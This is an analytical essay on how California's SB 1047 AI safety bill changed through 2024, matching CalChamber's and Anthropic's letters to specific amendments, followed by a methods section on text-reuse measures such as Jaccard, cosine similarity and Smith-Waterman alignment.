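SB 1047 covered models because of their size, and some large models might be harmless. The February bill therefore exempted a developer from most duties if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had hazardous capabilities, meaning that someone could use it to cause critical harm. The developer could make this "positive safety determination" before training, by showing that the model would perform worse than one already known to be safe, or after training, by testing the model.

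The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody could follow this rule, which it called a "perpetual catch-22". It said a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it before making the determination.

Senate staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill. They said developers only had to work out whether they could make a positive safety determination, and if they couldn't, they could still train the model with safeguards in place. Staff expected this to be the usual outcome. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) still described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training.

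Wiener then softened the rule twice. His April amendments made the assessment optional. On 5 June he lowered the standard to "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the second change but does not link it to a particular request.

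The Chamber's next letter repeated the April passage almost word for word with the new terms swapped in, even though the step it called a requirement had been optional for two months. This time it persuaded staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis quotes the complaint to explain why the exemption put developers in "an impossible position". Staff also argued that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. The committee deleted the exemption, which put every covered model under the bill's duties.

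The Chamber probably influenced the text here, though it can hardly have wanted the result. It had said that nobody could use the exemption, but the catch-22 affected only developers seeking an exemption before training. The committee also abolished the exemption for finished models that had passed their tests, which didn't have that problem. The Chamber's influence isn't certain, because the committee's second reason would have justified the deletion without any complaint from industry.

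The Chamber did better on two other changes of 20 June. The old text barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The new text replaced that bar with a requirement for "other reasonable measures". Developers also no longer had to implement all "covered guidance", which had included industry best practices, and only had to consider guidance from the state and from standards bodies. In April the coalition had criticised the guidance rule as too uncertain and complained that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. Staff explained neither change beyond a reference to "various language changes", so a researcher who read the analysis without comparing the texts would record a defeat for the Chamber and miss two concessions.

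### Full shutdown and fine-tuning

From February, the bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, including all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person". This alarmed open-source developers because they publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, for anyone to download and modify, and they can't switch off copies on other people's machines.

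Wiener's amendments of 5 June replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. That text also excluded copies supplied under licences granted automatically and without negotiation, as open-source licences usually are. The Chamber found the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

The privacy committee replaced the whole definition of "full shutdown" on 20 June. It now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and any derivatives that the developer controlled. The same amendments defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. Together, the two definitions meant that the shutdown duty no longer covered copies outside the developer's control, such as one on a stranger's computer. According to staff, developers could now build the shutdown capability into their hardware rather than the model.

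Staff explained that the old rule had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community". But they named no open-source developer or group that had asked for the change, and the letter they quoted was the Chamber's. In the same passage, the Chamber argued more broadly that liability should rest with users who intend harm. The committee did not go that far, and developers still had to take reasonable steps to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. The evidence is good enough to conclude that complaints about open-source models led to the narrower shutdown duty, but not to determine whose complaints mattered.

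The same redrafting closed a loophole that had favoured developers. The earlier text exempted derivative models from most requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. Staff pointed out that a company could have trained a model, copied it onto different hardware and claimed the copy was exempt.

Open-source developers had a related worry about fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. In the February bill, a fine-tuned model remained a derivative of the original however much training someone added, so the original developer kept some responsibility for it. On 5 June Wiener limited derivatives to models fine-tuned with no more than 25 percent of the computing power used for the original. MultiState calls derivative models a "sticking point" in the debate, and the Chamber's coalition conceded that recent amendments "take important steps in responding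 to the open-source community".

The committee's text of 20 June replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that reached this threshold created a new covered model, and whoever had done the fine-tuning became its developer. For a model originally trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the new threshold was slightly higher than the old one of 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, it was about an eighth of the old threshold of 2.5 × 10^26. The change therefore released the original developer after less fine-tuning for any model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

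Assembly staff doubted that even this limit was low enough. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. They estimated those examples at about 200,000 tokens, some 65 million times fewer. A developer could hardly guarantee the safety of a model if a stranger might add nearly a third as much training as it originally received. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027.

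Committee staff never explained where 3 × 10^25 came from. They described it as a condition already in SB 1047, although the 5 June text had only the 25 percent rule. The number first appears in the committee's proposed text, and it could have come from the staff, Wiener's office, a sponsor or a company.

### What Wiener had already agreed to change

The June analysis also lists work that Wiener had promised to continue after the hearing. He would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure enforcement and expand whistleblower protections, and he would move CalCompute from the Department of Technology to the state's university system. He also agreed to develop the structure of the new board overseeing the Frontier Model Division, refine an exemption for information that was already public, and bring the bill's terms closer to industry usage.

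These promises matter for judging later claims because Wiener had already agreed to revisit several of the disputed provisions by the time Anthropic sent its letter about the bill in late July. Comparing the promises with the California Legislature's text of 3 July shows how far he had carried them out by then.

Enforcement and whistleblower protections had changed a great deal. The bill now let the state's Labor Commissioner sue over whistleblower violations and let the state recover legal fees. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. The whistleblower protections now bound a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well. Employees could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one too small for the bill to cover, even if their employer had broken no law.

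Most of this made the bill stricter. A civil penalty still did not require that a model had caused harm, so Wiener's promise to restructure enforcement can't by itself explain the August amendments that weakened enforcement. The July text is the right one to compare with the requests in a letter credited with those amendments, because the June text had a different enforcement section.

CalCompute, by contrast, was still in the Department of Technology on 3 July, and the board had the same five seats. If CalCompute moved later, the June promise would be an obvious explanation, regardless of any letters about it in the meantime.

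The exemption for public information is the best-documented change of the period. The June amendments excluded harms from information that a model supplied if it was "otherwise publicly accessible". Staff immediately pointed out that, under their own wording, the public information might itself have come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on it. The 3 July version limited the exclusion to information accessible "from sources other than a covered model", which fixed the flaw. No record shows who wrote those seven words, but the June analysis, written two weeks before the change, records the problem and who raised it.

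### What the versions leave out

Few changes have such a clear history. A bill's text never records who proposed an amendment, and a procedural label can hide people who took part. For example, the record lists the public-information exemption as a committee amendment. Yet staff explained the purpose of the clause it replaced "according to the author and sponsors", so the sponsors had evidently discussed the problem with the committee or with Wiener's office. They may have suggested the new wording or only answered a question about the old clause.

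Some of the bill's wording is left over from earlier drafts and serves no purpose, though a researcher looking for hidden intentions could mistake it for evidence. On 20 June, the committee removed the definition of "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill in terms of critical harm, but the undefined phrase was still in the testing rules and the whistleblower section on 3 July. The February text also mistakenly used "policy" for "protocol" in two places, and the drafters corrected only one of them on 5 June.

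The phrase "in 2024" was left in the bill's main computing test by mistake and later deleted. Read literally, the deletion turned a rule about one year's models into a permanent one, so a critic could have argued convincingly that a safety group had quietly widened the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's footnote about the drafting mistake rules this out.

The same words also appeared in the alternative test, which covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". This test needed a fixed year for comparison because developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of computing. Wiener kept the phrase there until 5 June, when he removed the whole test and added the $100 million cost requirement.

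## Matching stakeholder letters to the August 2024 amendments

SB 1047's text stayed the same from 3 July to 19 August 2024. The next version dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, limited the fines developers could face and changed the standard of care they had to meet. Many people credit or blame Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for these changes because it had sent the legislature a detailed list of proposed amendments about three weeks before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted. Researchers can test that claim by comparing each item on the list with the final bill.

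### How to code a letter

Letters to legislatures mix requests with argument, so a researcher starts by listing the requests. Two requested changes should usually count separately if a drafter could easily make one without the other. The researcher then finds the version of the bill that the writer was responding to, since a letter can't have influenced text that was already there. Section numbers often identify the version. Anthropic's letter uses the section numbers from the 3 July version, so that version is the baseline.

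Each request gets one of three codes. It is adopted if the final text makes the change, even if the drafters added duties that the letter writer didn't want. It is partly adopted if the text makes some of the change or only moves towards it, and refused if the rule the writer objected to stays mostly unchanged. The researcher should base these codes on the enrolled bill, because press releases and news reports usually come out before the wording is final.

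The result measures preference attainment, or how closely the amendments match what the letter requested. To judge whether the letter influenced the bill, the researcher has to find out who else asked for the same changes, and whether the bill's author had already promised them or had something similar in the text. It also helps to start from a full list of the changes and see how many the letter does not account for.

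### What Anthropic proposed

On 23 July, Anthropic sent a support-if-amended letter to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, and copied in Wiener. Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if Wiener made all the changes it requested, and said that it "may or may not" support it if he made only some.

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose safety and security protocol fell short of the bill's standards, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this was premature because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, and had still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

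Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it, and the state could act against those that lied about it. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with the case of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

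The proposal would therefore have weakened the state's powers before a disaster but strengthened the case against a careless developer after one. Counting how many requests succeeded doesn't capture this trade-off.

Anthropic listed six main changes and nine that it called minor. It introduced the minor ones with "such as", so it may have wanted others too.

### Fifteen requests and their outcomes

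The table compares each request with the 3 July text and the California Legislature's enrolled text. The first six rows list the main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Enrolled text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for any violation from 2026; injunctions only after harm or with an imminent risk | Main fines only after harm or with an imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly adopted |
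| After a catastrophe, count the protocol's quality in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Similar factors, but only for proposed jury instructions | Four factors in the law itself, including the protocol's quality | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the covered-model threshold | Division sits inside that agency and sets computing thresholds | Division gone; agency can raise or lower the computing thresholds, and issues guidance and audit rules | Partly adopted |
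| Remove uniform pricing | Required | Removed | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Still required | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about the protocol or breaches of it | Covers breaches of any safety duty, and dangerous models of any size | Same scope | Refused |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test procedures | Protocol must set out replicable tests before training | Developer must keep replicable test records before release, "as and when reasonably possible" | Partly adopted |
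| Remove a possible ban on outside testing of untested models | Developer must assess a model before using it | Training and "reasonable evaluation" can come first | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers sign a statement of compliance; no mention of perjury | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and delete its catch-all category | No exclusion; catch-all included | No exclusion; catch-all included | Refused |
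| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Full copy goes to the Division | Developer publishes a redacted copy, sends it to the Attorney General, and keeps the full one while the model is available plus five years | Adopted |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors and subcontractors | They must not retaliate, and must run their own reporting process | They must not retaliate; only the developer must run a process | Partly adopted |
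| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | New at 3 × 10^25 operations | New at 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost is also over $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with "full securing", which keeps a few well-protected copies | Courts can order deletion | Deletion not mentioned, nor "full securing" | Partly adopted |
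| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

Of Anthropic's 15 requests, five succeeded, six partly succeeded and four failed. Its success rate can accurately be given as 33 percent (5 of 15), counting only the full successes, or 73 percent (11 of 15), counting the partial ones too.

Some of the codes are close calls. The Frontier Model Division could rise to a full success because the office disappeared, although Anthropic also wanted the agency to be able only to raise the computing threshold, so that the bill would cover fewer models over time, and the final text allowed it to move either way. The published protocol could arguably drop to a partial success, because developers still had to send documents to the state, though now to the Attorney General. The military request could rise to a partial success, because the August amendments exempted developers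 from safety duties that would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract. This gives military suppliers some help, but the exemption is different from the one requested and much narrower. With these alternatives, the strict count ranges from 4 to 6 and the lenient count from 11 to 12.

The perjury result is easy to confirm. Under the 3 July text, the bill imposed a "state-mandated local program" because it expanded the crime of perjury. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the enrolled bill marked "Local Program: NO", which is consistent with the bill no longer expanding that crime.

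If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the new $10 million condition for fine-tuning changes nothing until computing becomes about two-thirds cheaper or the agency lowers the computing threshold. At the assumed price, Anthropic's formula would have covered someone who spent $15 million fine-tuning a $100 million model, while the enrolled bill would not. For a model that originally cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, so the enrolled bill was stricter. Wiener took Anthropic's number but combined it with the existing test, which made the bill more lenient than Anthropic's proposal for fine-tuning models that originally cost less than $300 million.

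### "Halfway" and other verdicts

Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" in a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". This position was more favourable than its July one but fell short of the support it had promised for a complete set of changes.

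Counting each partial success as half a point gives 8 out of 15, or 53 percent, which is close to halfway. The agreement is reassuring, but this score gives a reporting deadline the same weight as the entire enforcement system. The main requests also come out at half, with two successes, two partial successes and two failures. Anthropic also had reasons to choose a word like "halfway", which let it welcome a bill it had helped to change without taking responsibility for the parts it disliked.

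Anthropic's August letter listed customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents and broad whistleblower protections among the issues Wiener had not addressed, which confirms three of the four failures in the table. Anthropic did not mention the fourth, the definition of critical harm, which may mean it cared less about that request.

Wiener was more positive. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes his statement that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed that "we've addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". The amendments did address some of those concerns, but Anthropic's central objection was to enforcement before harm, and in its letter a week later the company still put what remained of that enforcement at the top of its list of concerns.

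Wiener's statement is useful evidence of influence because he named the company, but it is less useful for tracing particular clauses, since he also mentioned "many others" and did not say whose comments led to which amendment. He also needed votes, so he may have wanted wavering legislators to think a leading AI company was now satisfied.

### What happened to enforcement

News coverage gave Anthropic particular credit for the enforcement change. Silicon Republic reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and called this "a suggestion made by Anthropic". Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, thought the bill's framework was still intact but listed "loosening legal liability" among the changes Anthropic had recommended. These accounts are not independent, because Consumer Watchdog cited the technology news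 site TechCrunch and Silicon Republic quoted a statement that Wiener had given to TechCrunch.

Both accounts overstated the change. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could sue over any violation, but could seek the main fine for developers only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic, since an injury to one person or damage to property would have been enough.

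The August amendments made injunctions easier to get, though Consumer Watchdog also wrote that the Attorney General could seek one only after an event. The July text had allowed injunctions only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk, and the enrolled bill dropped that condition. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was made to bring the bill closer to existing California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. On 21 August, Anthropic complained that the Attorney General could still enforce the whole bill through injunctions, "including before any harm has occurred".

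On fines, by contrast, Wiener limited the state's power more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal allowed the state to punish a developer that failed to publish a protocol or lied about one. Under the enrolled bill, that developer could face a court order, but not the main fine unless the violation also caused harm or an imminent risk. Anyone claiming that Anthropic weakened enforcement would have to explain why one part of the enrolled bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal and another part was stronger than the text Anthropic had complained about.

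### Who else had asked

Others had objected to many of these provisions before Anthropic did. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the Chamber of Commerce coalition's complaint about "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". Removing the perjury provision therefore matches a complaint the Chamber had made at least five weeks before Anthropic wrote. Because the Chamber opposed the whole bill, Wiener may have had less reason to bargain with it than with a company offering its support. But he could also have removed the provision to weaken one of the Chamber's best arguments, without caring whether the Chamber changed its position.

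CalChamber, a critic of the bill, and Anthropic, a potential supporter, both objected to its incident-reporting rules. Around the time of the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote in July, CalChamber called the rules unreasonable and vague, and said they would deter open-source development. Anthropic then asked for a 15-day deadline, but Wiener kept it at 72 hours.

The August amendments did more to meet the Chamber's argument that liability should rest with users who intend harm. They narrowed critical harm from harms that a model "caused or enabled" to those it "caused or materially enabled", and excluded harms that did not result from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be responsible if a bad actor made a safe model dangerous by modifying it but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.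 This falls well short of what the Chamber wanted, but Anthropic's list contains no closer match.

Two more critics wrote between Anthropic's letter and the committee's vote on 15 August. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, objected that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary, could shift and would burden start-ups. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, argued that the science behind the required safety tests was still immature and that the bill could harm open-source AI.

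Both letters overlap with Anthropic's. The $10 million condition for fine-tuning partly addresses the complaint about shifting thresholds because, as Calvin pointed out, no agency could change it. It was also an obvious concession to open-source developers, whose models other people fine-tune, and Calvin listed it as one. Lofgren's point about immature science is close to Anthropic's reason for wanting looser testing rules. All three letters arrived before the amendments, so we can't tell from their dates which one influenced the changes.

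OpenAI's public letter came too late to have shaped the August amendments. The company wrote to Wiener on 21 August, two days after the amended text became public, to oppose the bill and argue that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. OpenAI could still have raised particular provisions in private, since Wiener had said earlier that he had talked with the company about the bill.

Other organisations had also made their positions conditional on amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June list records the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Oakland Privacy as "support if amended". It records the software industry group BSA and California Life Sciences as "oppose unless amended". The list does not include the changes they requested. A researcher who had only Anthropic's letter would find many matches, some of which might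 also appear in these other organisations' letters.

In his overview, Calvin credited conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" and did not mention Anthropic. He wrote that startups and larger companies had given feedback on uniform pricing, and that unnamed stakeholders had worried about the cost of running the Frontier Model Division. As a sponsor's representative, he had an obvious reason to avoid suggesting that one company had negotiated the amendments. Even so, his account makes it hard to attribute either deletion to Anthropic alone.

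Two small details point more specifically to Anthropic's letter. The first is the dollar threshold for fine-tuning. The July text had none, Anthropic suggested $10 million, and that figure appeared in August. Someone else could have come up with it, since it is a round number and a tenth of the bill's existing $100 million threshold. The second is how long developers had to keep their protocol. Anthropic asked for five years, and the enrolled text required developers to keep it for five years after the model was no longer available. The July text had no such period, because developers would have filed the protocol with the state. But it did require companies to keep records on whistleblower complaints and cloud customers for seven years, so a drafter following the rest of the bill would probably have written seven.

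### The older text behind reasonable care

The reasonable-care clause looks like Anthropic's clearest success, although much of it was already in a less prominent part of the bill. The company asked for the quality of a developer's protocol to count in deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care". The enrolled bill made this one of four factors that were "relevant but not conclusive".

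The June text required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, which are standard explanations of the law that a judge can give to jurors. It also listed factors for the Division to consider, and Wiener's July version shortened that list. The factors in the August amendments closely follow both lists.

| Subject | June text | Text of 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
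| Comparison with other developers | Protocol "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of comparable developers | Same three adjectives, for "similarly situated developers" | Same three adjectives, for "developers of comparably powerful models" |
| Following the protocol | Protocol that the developer "faithfully implemented" | No separate factor | Whether the developer "faithfully implemented and followed" it |
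| Looking into risks | Whether the developer "investigated, documented, and accurately measured" them | "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management" | Same four nouns |

The list of factors is older than the 20 June amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's markup deletes a phrase about "hazardous capabilities" from one of the factors, so that factor must already have been in the 5 June version. Wiener had therefore published the idea of judging developers by their protocols nearly seven weeks before Anthropic asked for it.

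The July amendments removed the word "faithfully" from the June list, and the August text restored it. Anthropic's letter does not use the word, so the drafter of the August clause probably worked from the bill's earlier versions, or from a document based on them, rather than from the letter alone.

Anthropic may still have influenced where the factors ended up. In July they were only material for jury instructions that the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, could decline to adopt. In August they became part of the law that a court would have to apply. Anthropic had asked for a clause in the bill itself, so this change fits its letter well. However, abolishing the Frontier Model Division left nobody to draft the jury instructions, so a drafter who wanted to keep the factors had to move them, regardless of who had asked for the Division to be abolished.

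The August clause also applied more widely than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the protocol after a catastrophe, but the factors in the enrolled bill applied to any decision about whether a developer had taken the required reasonable care, including in a lawsuit before any harm.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The July text had required a protocol that would provide reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enrolled text required developers to take reasonable care to avoid such a risk, a standard Calvin described as the most common in existing liability law. Anthropic had criticised the testing needed for "reasonable assurance" and had used the phrase "reasonable care" in its own proposal, but its list did not include replacing one with the other. The company may well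 have prompted the change, but the letter alone can't show it, because any lawyer wanting a familiar alternative would probably have chosen the same words.

### Changes that Anthropic did not request

Matching a letter to a bill shows how many of the writer's requests succeeded, but not what share of the amendments those requests could explain. Calvin's overview is a good starting point for estimating that share because it lists the August amendments under 19 headings. Ten headings correspond at least partly to an item in Anthropic's letter. The other nine do not, if the general switch to reasonable care is counted among them.

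Some of the unrequested changes made the bill stricter. The July text required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on auditing developers. The enrolled text instead required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors, introduced fines for auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations, and required developers to publish redacted audit reports. Anthropic had asked for none of this and had wanted the state to have less power to set standards. On 21 August it complained that the agency could now impose binding requirements on auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill. It worried that this could bring back some of the enforcement Wiener had just removed.

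Someone therefore wanted tougher audits while Anthropic wanted a lighter bill, but the record does not show who. It may have been the sponsors or the committee staff, who had already made audits compulsory in June. Stricter auditing may also have been part of a bargain to abolish the office that would have supervised developers directly.

The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine. The new seats included experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure security, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not mentioned the board, and its plan would have left the board with very little to do. Wiener had promised in June to develop the board's structure and to move CalCompute into the state's university system. The August amendments did both, so the summer letters aren't needed to explain these changes.

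His June promise to expand whistleblower protections also helps explain why Anthropic failed to get them narrowed. The July version had carried out that promise three weeks before Anthropic made its request, so he would have had to reverse himself to agree. As a practical concession, he let contractors' employees use the developer's reporting process, so that each contractor no longer had to run its own.

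Wiener kept the customer checks, but the enrolled text let cloud providers ask business customers for corporate contact details rather than information about particular people. Anthropic had wanted the whole section removed. The change fits better with the interests of privacy groups such as Oakland Privacy, though without their letters this is only a guess.

Calvin also described a narrower exception for harm caused by public information. After the August amendments, the information had to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Calvin explained that the exception would no longer cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. The change continued work that Wiener had promised the privacy committee, and it made the bill stricter for everyone, including Anthropic.

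At least one change may have been an accident. The enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the original developer might have had no duties towards it. A court could have avoided this by reading the cost as part of the upper limit. Someone most likely copied the new $10 million condition into this definition from that of a covered model, where it made sense. A critic could have mistaken the result for a loophole that a company had lobbied for.

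### The version of 22 August

The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 22 August, six days before it voted. The enrolled text combines the changes of 19 and 22 August, but most public claims about Anthropic concern the amendments announced on 15 August.

Most of the outcomes in the table were settled before the floor amendments. Calvin's overview and Anthropic's second letter both predate the 22 August version, and together they describe 13 of the 15 outcomes in terms that match the enrolled bill. The other two outcomes concern Anthropic's request about critical harm, which failed, and its request about outside testing.

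The enrolled bill granted the outside-testing request by letting developers use a model for "reasonable evaluation" before completing the required assessment. Neither Calvin nor Anthropic mentioned that exemption, so it is a good candidate for a change made on 22 August. Other good candidates are the exemption for conflicts with federal contracts, the clause on cloud customers' personal information, the earlier start date for audits, and a new instruction to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Calvin was writing a summary and may have left some of these out, so his silence is only weak evidence of when they were added.

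The auditing section contains a trace of late editing. The enrolled text set fines for auditors who violated "paragraph (6)", but that paragraph covered developers publishing their audit reports, and the ban on misrepresentation by auditors was in paragraph 7. Someone probably inserted a paragraph higher up after the penalty clause was written and forgot to update the reference. Calvin had already described the misrepresentation penalty as part of the 15 August amendments, so the penalty clause was not first added on the floor, though the extra paragraph may have been.

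## Detecting copied language by computer

One person can compare Anthropic's letter with SB 1047 in an afternoon, but comparing every AI bill, standards document and lobbying paper of the period by hand would take far too long. Researchers looking for the origin of a clause therefore often start with text-reuse software, which looks for passages in two documents with the same or nearly the same wording. It scores each pair so that a person can read the closest matches first.

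Researchers have used text-matching programs to follow provisions from one bill in Congress to another and to find lobby groups' model bills in state legislatures. Campaigners have similarly compared lobbyists' papers with amendments in the European Parliament.

### Preparing the documents

Researchers first clean the text, usually by putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation, headings and tables of contents. Many also cut words down to their stems, so that "walked" and "walking" both become "walk". If a plain-text copy runs old and new wording together, the program will analyse a text that the legislature never considered.

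Researchers split long documents into passages because a copied page is easy to miss in a 900-page bill. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) divides bills into sections, since under federal drafting rules each section should contain a single proposition where possible. Its dataset covers every version of every bill introduced in Congress in 2009 and 2010, a total of 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills, with 119,704 distinct sections.

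Comparing every section with every other would have required 7.2 billion comparisons, so Wilkerson and colleagues kept only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences. This left about 1.6 million pairs to score in detail. Such a filter limits what a study can find, because pairs that fail it are never scored. A single copied passage must run at least 14 words to contain five overlapping ten-word sequences, so the filter would miss a drafter who copied only one distinctive 12-word clause.

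### Three ways to measure overlap

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The simplest comparison lists the n-grams in each passage and counts how many appear in both. Jaccard overlap turns that count into a score between 0 and 1:

J(A, B) = n-grams in both A and B ÷ distinct n-grams in either A or B

Two phrases from SB 1047 make a small example. The June text's factors for jury instructions included whether a developer had "investigated, documented, and accurately measured" the risks. The 3 July text referred instead to "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management". After stemming, the phrases become:

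- June: investig, document, and, accur, measur
- July: investig, document, evalu, and, manag

The phrases contain seven distinct words between them and share three, so their Jaccard overlap for single words is 3/7, or 0.43. For two-word sequences it falls to 1/7, or 0.14, because only "investig document" appears in both. They share no three-word sequence. Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss more edited copies.

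Jaccard overlap also works badly when one document is much longer than the other. If a bill with 10,000 distinct n-grams contained all of a memo with 100, the score would be only 0.01. Another measure, containment, divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the memo, so it would be 1.

Cosine similarity gives each word a weight and compares the two lists of weights:

cos(A, B) = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

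Here a and b are a word's weights in the two passages, and each sum runs over all the words. A common weight is the number of times the word appears in the passage, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore get more weight, and a word found in every passage gets a weight of 0, because log 1 is 0. If "and" appears in every passage and the other stems all have equal weight, each SB 1047 phrase has four stems with nonzero weight, and the two phrases share two of them. Their cosine similarity is 2 ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.5.

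Cosine similarity on single words ignores their order, which the Smith-Waterman algorithm takes into account. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published it in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching stretch anywhere in two texts and tolerates small edits. Matching words add points, while a mismatch (one word in place of another) or a gap (a word found in only one text) takes points away. The algorithm fills in a table in which H(i, j) is the best score for a stretch ending at word i of one text and word j of the other:

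H(i, j) = the largest of
- 0
- H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j)
- H(i−1, j) − g
- H(i, j−1) − g

The term s(i, j) is the match or mismatch score for the two words, and g is the penalty for a gap. The table starts with a row and a column of zeros. The option with s(i, j) pairs the two words, and the options with g leave one of them out. The zero option keeps the running score from going negative, so unrelated text before a copied passage does not lower that passage's score.

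### A worked alignment

The table below applies the algorithm to the two SB 1047 phrases, with 2 points for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap. The public datasets from Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for finding copied text in state bills, are based on the same weights. The rows are the June phrase and the columns are the July phrase. The table omits the starting zeros.

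| | investig | document | evalu | and | manag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| investig | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| document | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| and | 0 | 3 | 3 | **5** | 4 |
| accur | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| measur | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first pair of words matches, for a score of 2, and the next pair raises it to 4. The July phrase then has "evaluation" where the June phrase has nothing, so the gap lowers the score to 3. The match on "and" brings it to 5, the highest number in the table. Continuing would only lose points, because none of the remaining words match. Tracing the steps back from the 5 gives the alignment:

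- June: investig, document, (gap), and
- July: investig, document, evalu, and

The score depends heavily on choices made beforehand. Without stemming, only "and" would match and the score would be 2. If a match scored 3 points, a mismatch −2 and a gap −3, the gap penalty would cancel the points for matching "and". The longer alignment would then tie with "investig document" alone at 6 points.

Both scores are far below the cutoffs used in real searches. Data Science for Social Good found a decent set of matches by keeping only scores above 100, which requires more than 50 matching words. Wilkerson and colleagues scored individual characters and used a cutoff of 1,046, which requires more than 520 matching characters, or roughly 90 words. They also subtracted 5 points for opening a gap but only half a point for each character in it, since someone who inserts a long phrase has made only one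 edit.

### Removing boilerplate and checking by hand

Bills share a lot of wording that has nothing to do with their policies. Two states' bills may both begin "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", and at 3 points per matching word, that phrase alone scores 27. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used that weight to analyse a collection of state bills and reported a median score of only 18.

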